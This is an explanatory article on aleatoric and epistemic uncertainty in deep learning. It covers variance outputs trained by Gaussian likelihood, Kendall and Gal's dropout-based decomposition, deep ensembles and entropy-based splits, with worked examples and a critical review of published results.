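# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep learning, and what a network's predicted variance does and does not say

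## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (the rolling of dice), is the spread in outcomes that would remain for given inputs even if we knew the true relation between inputs and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), is uncertainty about that relation, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The distinction matters for neural networks because many of them output a variance with each prediction. Their designers intend this variance to measure aleatoric uncertainty, but users can easily mistake it for a measure of how well the model has learned the relation for those inputs.

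When a network estimates the distance to every surface in an ordinary camera image, a featureless wall gives it almost nothing to work from. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) expect very high uncertainty in this case, but a confident prediction for an image with rich texture and strong vanishing lines. The training data may already include thousands of blank walls, and thousands more would hardly improve the estimate. If the camera instead faces an object on the road of a kind that appears nowhere in the training data, the image may be perfectly sharp, and a person might judge the distance at a glance, but the network has not learned to relate this kind of image to a distance. A few hundred pictures of similar objects could fix that.

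Real cases are often harder to classify. Kendall and Gal cite the first fatality from an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe what appears to be the same crash as an example of epistemic uncertainty, following an earlier analysis that attributed it to extremely rare circumstances. But a white surface against a bright sky also makes a low-contrast image, so the image itself may have caused some of the difficulty.

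A single probability cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, though they could look up the word in a dictionary and could not look up the result of the flip. Similarly, a gambler should give heads a probability of one half both for a coin he knows is fair and for a coin he knows nothing about, if every possible bias seems equally likely to him.

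Let y be a numerical outcome, x the inputs, μ(x) the true average of y at x, and σ²(x) the true variance of y around that average. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as σ²(x) and epistemic uncertainty as all the remaining uncertainty in a prediction. The noise is homoscedastic if σ² is the same for every input and heteroscedastic if it varies with the input. Depth estimation has heteroscedastic noise, since a blank wall is consistent with a wider range of distances than a textured corridor.

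### How a network comes to output a variance

An ordinary regression network has one output unit, whose value μ̂(x) estimates μ(x). Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared residuals, where a residual is the difference y − μ̂(x) between the observed target and the predicted mean. The trained network outputs one number per input and does not indicate how much the outcome tends to differ from it.

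*Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) proposed adding a second output unit for the variance. An exponential function keeps its value, σ̂²(x), positive. The variance unit had its own hidden layer, connected both to the raw input and to the hidden units that served the mean. *Estimating data dispersion using neural networks* (Boyd and White, 1994) presented a related scheme. The general approach of training a network by likelihood to predict a mean and a variance was still the de facto standard in 2022, according to *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022).

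The difficulty is what to train the second unit on. A data set lists an outcome for every input, but it has no column of correct variances. Nix and Weigend's answer was to assume that outcomes scatter around the mean in a normal distribution, and to choose the weights under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of the normal density, and dropping a constant, gives the loss for one data point:

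(y − μ̂)²/(2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian NLL. Its left-hand term is the squared residual divided by twice the predicted variance, so a large residual adds less to the loss where the predicted variance is large. Minimizing this term alone would drive the variance towards infinity everywhere. The logarithm prevents that because it grows with the variance regardless of the residual.

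If a prediction misses by 2 metres, the loss is 2.00 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4, and 1.51 with a variance of 16. If it misses by only 0.1 metres, the loss is 0.69 with a variance of 4 and −1.80 with a variance of 0.01. For one isolated point, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared residual, which is 4 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. When many data points have similar inputs and the network must give them similar variances, the best value is the average of their squared residuals.

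That is why nobody has to supply labels for uncertainty. The residuals do the work, and they come free with the ordinary targets. Nix and Weigend wrote that the procedure "invents" a target for the variance unit, and they noted that it amounts to training a separate network to predict squared errors. (The division by σ̂² also changes how strongly each point pulls on the mean, an effect that Kendall and Gal later presented as an advantage.)

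### What the predicted variance contains

The average squared residual at an input x is the noise variance σ²(x) plus the square of the error in the predicted mean. If the noise there has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the predicted mean is off by 1 metre, the average squared residual is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. A variance unit that fits its target well will output about 1.01, even though the noise variance is only 0.01.

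Statisticians split the error of the mean further by imagining repeating the same training procedure on fresh samples of data. Bias is the systematic error that remains after averaging the predictions from all those runs. The rest of the error is variation from one run to the next. Gruber and colleagues write the expected squared error of a prediction as the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the prediction across training sets, and the squared bias. Only the noise variance is aleatoric. In practice, nobody can compute these terms directly from real data, because the true mean is unknown.

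Nix and Weigend described the predicted variance as the sum of the underlying noise and the "model misspecification", and they ran one experiment in which noise dominated and another in which misspecification did. For the first, they generated 1,000 synthetic training points from the curve sin(3x)·sin(5x) and added normally distributed noise whose variance they set. On 100,000 further points, 67.0% of the residuals fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution.

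Such a count checks calibration, which means that outcomes fall inside the predicted ranges as often as the predictions imply. The network passed comfortably here because, with enough data and a suitable model, its residuals were nearly all noise.

Their other data set recorded the fluctuating intensity of a laser. They knew in advance that the noise came from rounding the signal to 8 bits, was roughly uniform, and never exceeded half a unit. A variance output that measured only noise would have given almost the same small number for every input. Instead, the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50, a floor they had imposed, to 6.92. It was high where the network approximated the laser's dynamics poorly, including around sudden changes in the oscillation. Nix and Weigend deliberately used the output to find where the model was weak. This is a valid use, but an output that tracks the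 model's weaknesses is close to the opposite of what people now mean by aleatoric uncertainty. On the evaluation points, 63.1% of the residuals fell within one predicted standard deviation and 88.0% within two, so large errors were more common than the predicted variance implied.

The estimate can also be too low because a flexible network can overfit its training points, noise included, which makes its residuals on those points smaller than the noise. Nix and Weigend guarded against this by fitting the mean on one half of the data and making the first fit of the variance on the other half. They warned that skipping this precaution risks seriously underestimating the variance.

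All of this applies to inputs like those in the training data. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike them, such as the strange object on the road. Training included no residuals from similar inputs, so the predicted variance there is an extrapolation and may be large or small. Kendall and Gal stated that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify such inputs, so their method adds a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

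### Why the label depends on the model and its inputs

The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argued for a more practical view than treating noise as a fixed property of the world. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (an older form of "aleatoric") if the modeler foresees no such possibility. They write that the two terms have a clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval.

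The aleatoric uncertainty in a die roll depends on which inputs are measured. To a player who sees only the results, the roll is pure chance. Gruber and colleagues observe that if someone could measure the die's starting position and every rotation, physics would determine the outcome and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain.

The depth camera allows a small calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the blank walls in a data set stand 2 metres away and half stand 4 metres away, that the images look identical, and that the recorded distances carry a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The best prediction from the image alone is 3 metres. The variance around it is 1 from the mixture of near and far walls plus 0.01 from the measurement error, 1.01 in total, and more images will not lower it. Now add a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser pulses,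 and let its reading distinguish near walls from far ones. For a model with both inputs the remaining variance is 0.01. The other 1.00 was noise to the camera-only model, and it turns out to have been a fact about the wall that a second instrument could supply. (The total of 1.01 is also exactly what the badly fitted input produced earlier, with a quite different cause.)

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a relation with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. For example, a network given a new lidar input still has to learn how the lidar readings relate to the quantity it predicts.

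When an input is missing, the predicted variance can be right on average but wrong for individual cases. Gruber and colleagues mention labels from annotators of unequal reliability. If half the recorded distances have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and half 0.5, and no input distinguishes the two groups, the correct variance for the mixture is 0.13. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.36 metres, which is far too large for the careful measurements and too small for the careless ones.

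Recent work still treats the split as relative. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modeling convention that depends on the model class and the set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that otherwise counts as irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes aleatoric uncertainty as becoming epistemic when the model of analysis changes.

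Although the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a convention, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen valued it because engineers can use it to identify which uncertainties further effort might reduce. They also valued it because epistemic uncertainty can make errors depend on one another. If a depth network overestimates the distance to an unfamiliar object in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next ten, so averaging the frames will reduce the error far less than it would if the errors were independent.

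Modelers have to estimate the noise level too. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider engineers who work out the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but the engineers infer its statistics from historical records, so Li and colleagues describe the engineers' models of the aleatory uncertainty as inherently epistemic. A network's σ̂²(x) is likewise an estimate from limited data, even when it is meant to capture only noise.

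### Three misreadings of the predicted variance

One error is to mistake aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. For example, a team sees that a model for estimating distance predicts high variance on blank walls, concludes that the model has seen too few of them, and pays for more images of the same kind. More images don't narrow the range of distances that a blank image could show, so the team needed another sensor.

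A network's failure to learn can also be mistaken for noise. On the laser data, the predicted variance was high because the network fitted badly, and anyone who read it as irreducible would have stopped improving a model that could still get better. Training can make this problem worse. Nix and Weigend found that if the variance has much influence early on, the network gives less weight to points it has not yet fitted, as though they lay in noisy regions, and then learns little more about them.

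The remaining misreading is to treat low predicted variance as a sign of low epistemic uncertainty, and it is probably the most dangerous one for a vehicle on the road. A small σ̂²(x) means at best that residuals were small on similar training data. When the vehicle meets an object unlike any in the training images, the network may output a wrong distance with a small variance.

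## How did Kendall and Gal divide a prediction's uncertainty in two?

A single predicted distance and variance cannot show whether the training data would have supported a quite different distance. Kendall and Gal therefore ran many slightly different versions of the network on the same image. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much the predicted distances differed between versions, and aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the variances that the versions output.

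### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training finds a single value for each weight. The distribution starts as a prior, for example a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weight settings that make the observed targets likely and lowers the probability of the others. The result is the posterior, p(W | X, Y), where W is the set of all weights and X and Y are the training inputs and targets. The network's prediction is an average over all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

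After training on thousands of pictures of textured corridors, the weight settings that remain probable will predict nearly the same distance for another corridor. Their predictions for the strange object on the road can differ widely, because nothing in training forced those predictions to match.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed targets averaged over every possible weight setting, and that average has no analytic solution. Researchers therefore use variational inference: they choose a simpler family of distributions, q(W), and search it for the member closest to the posterior. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

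### Dropout as the approximation

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it sets a random fraction of the hidden units to zero, which stops units from becoming too dependent on one another. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained this way already provides a usable q(W), which can be sampled by setting random columns of the trained weight matrices to zero. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, minimizes the divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to functions).

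If that is right, leaving dropout on after training samples plausible networks. This procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network T times on the same input with a new random mask each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance estimates the model's uncertainty. The procedure works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani tried it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, and had networks extrapolate well past the end of the record. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. The prediction was still senseless when dropout was on, but it had a wide band of uncertainty around it.

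Their formula for the total variance added a constant, 1/τ, to the variance of the T outputs to account for noise. The constant was the same for every input and followed from settings such as the dropout rate and the weight penalty. Kendall and Gal replaced it with a variance that the network predicts for each input, as Nix and Weigend had done in 1994.

### A split output and a log variance

Kendall and Gal's network ends in two outputs, the mean μ̂ and the variance σ̂². Both depend on the input and on the weights drawn for each forward pass. For depth estimation, the network outputs both for every pixel, and the loss is the Gaussian NLL averaged over pixels. Dropout stays on throughout training, so each step computes the loss with one random draw of the weights.

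In practice, the second output is the logarithm of the variance, s = log σ̂². The loss for one pixel is then

½ exp(−s) (y − μ̂)² + ½ s

This is the Gaussian NLL written in terms of the log variance. If the network output the variance directly, a training step might move it from 0.01 to zero, where the loss divides by zero, or to −0.02, where the logarithm is undefined. The log variance can be any real number, because its exponential is always positive. Nix and Weigend also used an exponential to keep the variance positive.

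The slopes that drive training are also milder. With a residual of 1 metre and a predicted variance of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance is −4,950, but with respect to s it is −49.5. (Kendall and Gal used the term loss attenuation for the smaller influence of points with high predicted variance.)

In their vision experiments, Kendall and Gal replaced the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution because they found that it typically performed better on such tasks. The Laplace loss uses the absolute residual. Uncertainty divides into two kinds in the same way with either distribution.

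### Adding up the passes

At test time, T passes through the network give T pairs of a mean μ̂ₜ and a variance σ̂ₜ². Kendall and Gal used 50 passes. Their estimate of the total variance is

Var(y) ≈ [ (1/T) Σ μ̂ₜ² − ((1/T) Σ μ̂ₜ)² ] + (1/T) Σ σ̂ₜ²

The expression in brackets is the variance of the sampled means, which is the epistemic part. The last term is the average of the sampled variances, which is the aleatoric part.

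They stated the formula without deriving it. It follows from the law of total variance, which Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used for the same purpose. Fix one set of weights W, and let the outcome have mean μ_W and variance σ_W² under those weights. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so

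E[y² | W] = σ_W² + μ_W²

Averaging both sides over the weights gives E[y²] = E[σ_W²] + E[μ_W²]. The overall mean of y is E[μ_W], and subtracting its square leaves

Var(y) = E[σ_W²] + (E[μ_W²] − (E[μ_W])²) = E[σ_W²] + Var(μ_W)

Replacing each expectation with an average over T passes gives Kendall and Gal's formula. The derivation uses only means and variances, so the noise does not have to be normal.

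Two invented inputs with three passes each show how differently the parts can behave. Take the predictions as distances in metres.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Means in the three passes | 9, 10, 11 | 6, 10, 14 |
| Variance in each pass | 4 | 0.25 |
| Average prediction | 10 | 10 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Aleatoric variance | 4 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 4.67 | 10.92 |

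For A, the means deviate from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the squares of these deviations average 2/3. For B, the deviations are −4, 0 and 4, and their squares average 32/3.

Suppose a driving system asks for a second sensor reading whenever the predicted variance exceeds 1. It would ask for one on A but not on B, even though the means from B's three passes differ by up to 8 metres, because each pass predicts a standard deviation of only half a metre. Someone who ran the network once on B, with dropout off, would see a small variance and no sign of the disagreement. More training images like B should bring its means together. For A, more images could remove at most 0.67 of the total variance of 4.67, if the estimates are right.

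Three passes are too few for real use. The formula divides by T, the number of passes, so on average it underestimates the variance of the means by a fraction 1/T, which is a third with three passes and 2% with 50.

### The version for classification

A classifier outputs one score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Kendall and Gal let the network predict a mean and a standard deviation for every logit. They then drew random logits from those normal distributions, passed each draw through the softmax, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The average has no known closed form, which is why they sampled. Only this last step needs repeating, so it adds little computation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability given to the correct class. (The published formula leaves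 out the minus sign.)

Suppose two classes have mean logits of 2 and 0. Without noise, the first class gets a probability of 0.88. If its logit has a standard deviation of 3 instead, three draws might be −1, 2 and 5. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.27, 0.88 and 0.99, which average 0.71. If the label is the first class, the noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.34. If the label is the second class, perhaps by an annotator's mistake, the noise lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.25. Training therefore favours a large standard deviation on images whose labels the network often fails to predict.

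The noise on the logits covers only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal again ran the network with random dropout masks. They reported aleatoric uncertainty as an entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the logits. Unlike the two parts of the regression formula, these quantities have different units and do not sum to a total.

### Splitting entropy instead of variance

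Depeweg and colleagues set out a division that does sum to a total and works for classes as well as numbers. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a set of classes with probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, and with logarithms to base 2 it comes in bits. Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The division is

H[y | x] = E_W(H[y | x, W]) + I(y; W | x)

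The left side is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the weights. The first term on the right is the average entropy when the weights are fixed, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The other term represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, or the average amount by which knowing the weights would reduce the entropy of the outcome.

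If two passes of a classifier both give "head" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit, each pass also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0. This is how a model should treat a fair coin. If one pass gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each pass has only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. This is much closer to the uncertainty of someone guessing whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail".

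Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much observing the outcome at x is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Depeweg and colleagues used this to choose which data to collect. In one test, the noise varied with the input, and most training points fell in three clusters. Mutual information was high in the sparse regions between clusters, but total entropy failed to pick them out. After 150 rounds of choosing new points, the model's average log-likelihood on test data was −1.79 when it used mutual information to choose them and −1.92 when it used total entropy (higher is better). On a problem where epistemic and total uncertainty had similar shapes, the scores were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

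The identity is older. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes it as a classical result of information theory and cites a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues as one of its applications in machine learning. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calls it the most widely used decomposition. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the law of total variance as its analogue for regression. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) used it as the main decomposition in their tests and found that its two halves were strongly correlated.

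The variance and entropy versions can disagree about the size of the epistemic part. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that they roughly match when each sampled model predicts a near-normal distribution with about the same variance everywhere, and that they differ when predictions have several peaks or the noise varies strongly. For example, if the three passes count equally and their noise is normal, the mutual information is about 0.11 bits for input A and 1.58 bits for input B. The figure for B is the maximum for three passes, log₂ 3, because the three distributions hardly overlap. If B's means were 0, 10 and 20, its epistemic variance would rise from 10.67 to 66.67, but its mutual information would stay at 1.58 bits. Variance seems more useful for a car that must account for how far off its distance estimate might be.

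Mutual information is not highest when a learner is completely ignorant, as Wimmer and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 paper that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites. For the gambler who thinks every possible bias of a coin equally likely, the average entropy over those biases is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If he learned that the coin had either two heads or two tails, the mutual information would rise to 1 bit, although he would have ruled out nearly every bias he had considered possible. A flip would then teach him more, so the measure is sensible for choosing data but less so as a measure of ignorance.

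### Deep ensembles

Dropout is only one way of obtaining several plausible networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks from scratch, with five as their recommended number. Each network has a mean output and a variance output and learns by the Gaussian NLL. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different random order. (The recipe also included an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed inputs.)

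All five networks train on the full data set. Statisticians often give each member of an ensemble its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse.

They treat the ensemble as an equal mixture of M normal distributions. Its variance is

(1/M) Σ (σ̂ₘ² + μ̂ₘ²) − μ̄²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Collecting the terms in μ̂ gives the variance of the means plus the average of the variances, which is Kendall and Gal's formula with networks in place of passes. If the figures for A and B came from three separately trained networks, the arithmetic would be identical. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the total and did not report the parts separately, though they described the variance output as capturing ambiguity in the targets and the ensemble as capturing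 "model uncertainty". Gillis and Trappenberg write out the two parts and label them aleatoric and epistemic.

A common method at the time was to train several ordinary networks on squared error and use the variance of their predictions as the total uncertainty. This omits the formula's aleatoric part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and found that it did worse than learning the variance. Combining five networks with learned variances helped most at inputs far from the data.

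An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train and M times as much storage as a single network. But it needs only M passes at test time, typically five, compared with the 50 that Kendall and Gal ran with dropout. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, adding more than five networks brings diminishing returns.

### What the formula assumes

The law of total variance holds for any distribution over weights, including a bad one. The first term measures epistemic uncertainty only if the sampled models differ as much as the training data allow, and the calculation does not test whether they do. If every sampled model predicts nearly the same wrong distance, the epistemic variance will be close to zero.

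There are good reasons to doubt that the variance from dropout measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a toy network's output is the sum of ten weights of 1.25, each kept with probability 0.8. The output averages 10 and has a variance of 2.5, whether the weights came from a hundred training examples or a million. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) analysed a similar simple network and found that the spread depends on the dropout rate and the number of units, and does not shrink with more data. The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value. In the toy network, doubling the weights would double the output and quadruple the variance, even with no increase in epistemic uncertainty.

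Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2016. They argued that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, so they found it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble, at least when the dropout rate is not tuned to the data. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) adds that the dropout distribution always has several peaks, even when the true posterior has only one, and calls this an artefact of the design.

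Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether a dropout network's uncertainty grows where data are missing. They generated up to 150 points from a known curve, left a gap in the middle, and fitted a dropout network and two standard Bayesian models. Both Bayesian models became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's uncertainty stayed nearly constant across the whole range. Pooling dropout networks trained from different random starts did increase the uncertainty where data were missing, because the networks differed more there. These were small networks on artificial curves, and the researchers say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments. But the tests were easy, so the failure counts against using a single dropout network to estimate epistemic uncertainty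 without checking the estimate.

Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the advantage of ensembles to the fact that networks trained from different starting points reach separate solutions that fit the data about equally well, whereas dropout masks produce variations on one trained solution. But the members of a deep ensemble share an architecture, a training procedure and usually every training example, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training and does not directly show how the predictions would change with another sample of data.

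The epistemic term leaves out any error that all the members share. Suppose the true average distance is 13 metres, the noise variance is 0.25, and three networks all predict 10. If their variance outputs fit the residuals well, each will be 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. The aleatoric variance is then 9.25 and the epistemic variance is 0, though nearly all of the expected squared error comes from a mistake that a better model could correct. *Position* (2025) demonstrated this with a deep ensemble on synthetic data that had almost no noise. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was too high, and the epistemic uncertainty stayed low despite the systematic error.

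## What did Kendall and Gal's experiments show?

Kendall and Gal tested their two uncertainty estimates indirectly, because the true noise variance in a street photograph is unknown. They checked whether modelling uncertainty improved the predictions, and whether high uncertainty accompanied large errors. They also trained on less data and tested on unfamiliar images to see which of the two estimates would change.

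### Data sets and models

Kendall and Gal used two tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. One is depth estimation from a single image. The other is semantic segmentation, in which the network labels each pixel with a class, such as road or cyclist.

Kendall and Gal used CamVid for road scenes. It has 367 training images and 233 test images, with 11 classes. They used NYUv2, which has 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, for both depth estimation and segmentation into 40 classes. Make3D has 400 training and 134 test images with distances from a laser scanner, and they scored only pixels less than 70 metres away.

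Kendall and Gal based most of their models on DenseNet, a convolutional network, in a version with 103 layers and 9.4 million parameters. For indoor segmentation they started from DeepLab-LargeFOV instead. They compared four versions. The baseline outputs only a prediction. The aleatoric version also outputs a variance, or noisy logits for segmentation, and has one fixed set of weights. The epistemic version has no such output but averages 50 passes with random dropout masks, at a dropout rate of 0.2. The fourth version combines the aleatoric version's extra output with the epistemic version's averaging.

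Kendall and Gal train their depth models with a Laplace loss, which affects what the variance output means. They give this loss as |y − μ̂| exp(−s) + s, which is lowest when exp(s) equals the average absolute residual. That average is a distance in metres, and the matching Laplace distribution has a variance of twice its square. Kendall's doctoral thesis, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2017), writes the Laplace loss with a true standard deviation, as √2 |y − μ̂|/σ̂ + log σ̂. The published tables call the depth figures variances, but a network trained on the first loss would output something closer to an average error.

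### Accuracy

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels marked as that class in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number marked as that class in at least one of them. For depth, relative error is the absolute error divided by the true distance. Root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the average squared error, so a few very large errors can dominate it.

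| Version | CamVid IoU (%) | NYUv2 IoU (%) | Make3D relative error | Make3D RMS error (m) | NYUv2 relative error | NYUv2 RMS error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 | 0.117 | 0.517 |
| Aleatoric | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 | 0.112 | 0.508 |
| Epistemic | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 | 0.114 | 0.512 |
| Both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 | 0.110 | 0.506 |

In 2017, Kendall and Gal's combined model set a new record on CamVid, scoring 67.5 against 66.9 for the best earlier result in their comparison. Modelling both uncertainties accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.6-point lead, and a slightly better baseline accounts for the other 0.2. The tables give one score per model and don't show how much it would change if the same model were trained again.

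Other small choices can produce a gain of this size. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) learned the dropout rates during training instead of fixing them at 0.2. Their DenseNet scored 67.2 on CamVid without repeated sampling and 67.4 with it. Still, Kendall and Gal's four versions rank in the same order on CamVid and both NYUv2 tasks, which makes it less likely that the differences are pure luck.

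On Make3D, modelling both uncertainties reduced the relative error by 11% but raised the RMS error from 3.92 to 4.08 metres. A 2-metre miss adds much more to the relative error at 5 metres than at 60, so the model probably improved on near surfaces while making larger errors on some distant ones. The Laplace loss gives less weight to pixels with high predicted variance, which distant pixels often have. This can't fully explain the rise in RMS error, because the model with only aleatoric uncertainty uses the same weighting and its RMS error hardly changed.

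### Less training data and unfamiliar images

Kendall and Gal trained models on a quarter, a half and all of a data set to check that more data would reduce only the epistemic estimate. They also took models trained on Make3D or CamVid and ran them on NYUv2's indoor images. The figures below are averages over all the test pixels.

| Trained on | Tested on | RMS error (m) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
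|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

| Trained on | Tested on | IoU (%) | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic logit variance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
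| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The Make3D results on familiar images fit the theory well. Epistemic variance fell by 64% as the training data quadrupled, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. This counts in favour of Monte Carlo dropout, because in some very simple networks the spread between dropout masks does not shrink at all with more data. On CamVid, epistemic uncertainty fell by only 31%, and aleatoric entropy rose by almost half between the first two models before dropping again, which is more variation than "approximately constant" suggests.

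Gal and colleagues point out that when the dropout rate is fixed, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They argue that the rate should fall towards zero as the amount of data grows. To test this, they generated points from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, and let the network learn its dropout rates. With 10 points, the rates settled near 0.5. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic estimate was lower. The aleatoric estimate approached the correct value of 1, a check that isn't possible with real photographs. *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) tested the same type of DenseNet on CamVid and reports that learned rates generally gave better uncertainty estimates than the fixed rate of 0.2.

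The epistemic estimates rose on unfamiliar images in every case. For the model trained on all of Make3D, epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, and for the one trained on all of CamVid it rose almost ninefold. Kendall and Gal also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such images. Their depth results agree with this, with aleatoric variance falling slightly from 0.485 to 0.461, but their segmentation results contradict it, since aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264.

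A reviewer for the 2017 conference noticed the discrepancy and asked Kendall and Gal to explain it. They still repeated the claim without qualification on their conference poster, and it also appears in Kendall's thesis.

Both results are questionable tests of the claim. The depth network predicted higher aleatoric variance for distant surfaces, and the surfaces in a room are only a few metres away. Its variance could therefore have fallen because the rooms are small, regardless of their unfamiliarity. The segmentation network had only 11 road classes, and most things in a bedroom belong to none of them. No correct value of aleatoric entropy exists for a bed that must be classified as a road, a car or a tree. The higher entropy may come from the classifier spreading its probability over several wrong answers, which is epistemic uncertainty that the method labels as aleatoric. The safest reading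 is that the aleatoric estimate may rise or fall on unfamiliar images.

The Make3D results also cause a problem for anyone who wants a fixed alarm threshold. Suppose an engineer decides that an epistemic variance above 6 means "unfamiliar scene". The quarter-data model averages 7.73 on ordinary Make3D images, so it would often raise the alarm on familiar scenes. The full model averages 4.87 on indoor images it was never trained for, and would often stay silent. Part of this is reasonable, because the quarter-data model really does know less about Make3D. But the threshold would have to be set again for each model. (On CamVid a threshold of 5 would separate the averages for both models.)

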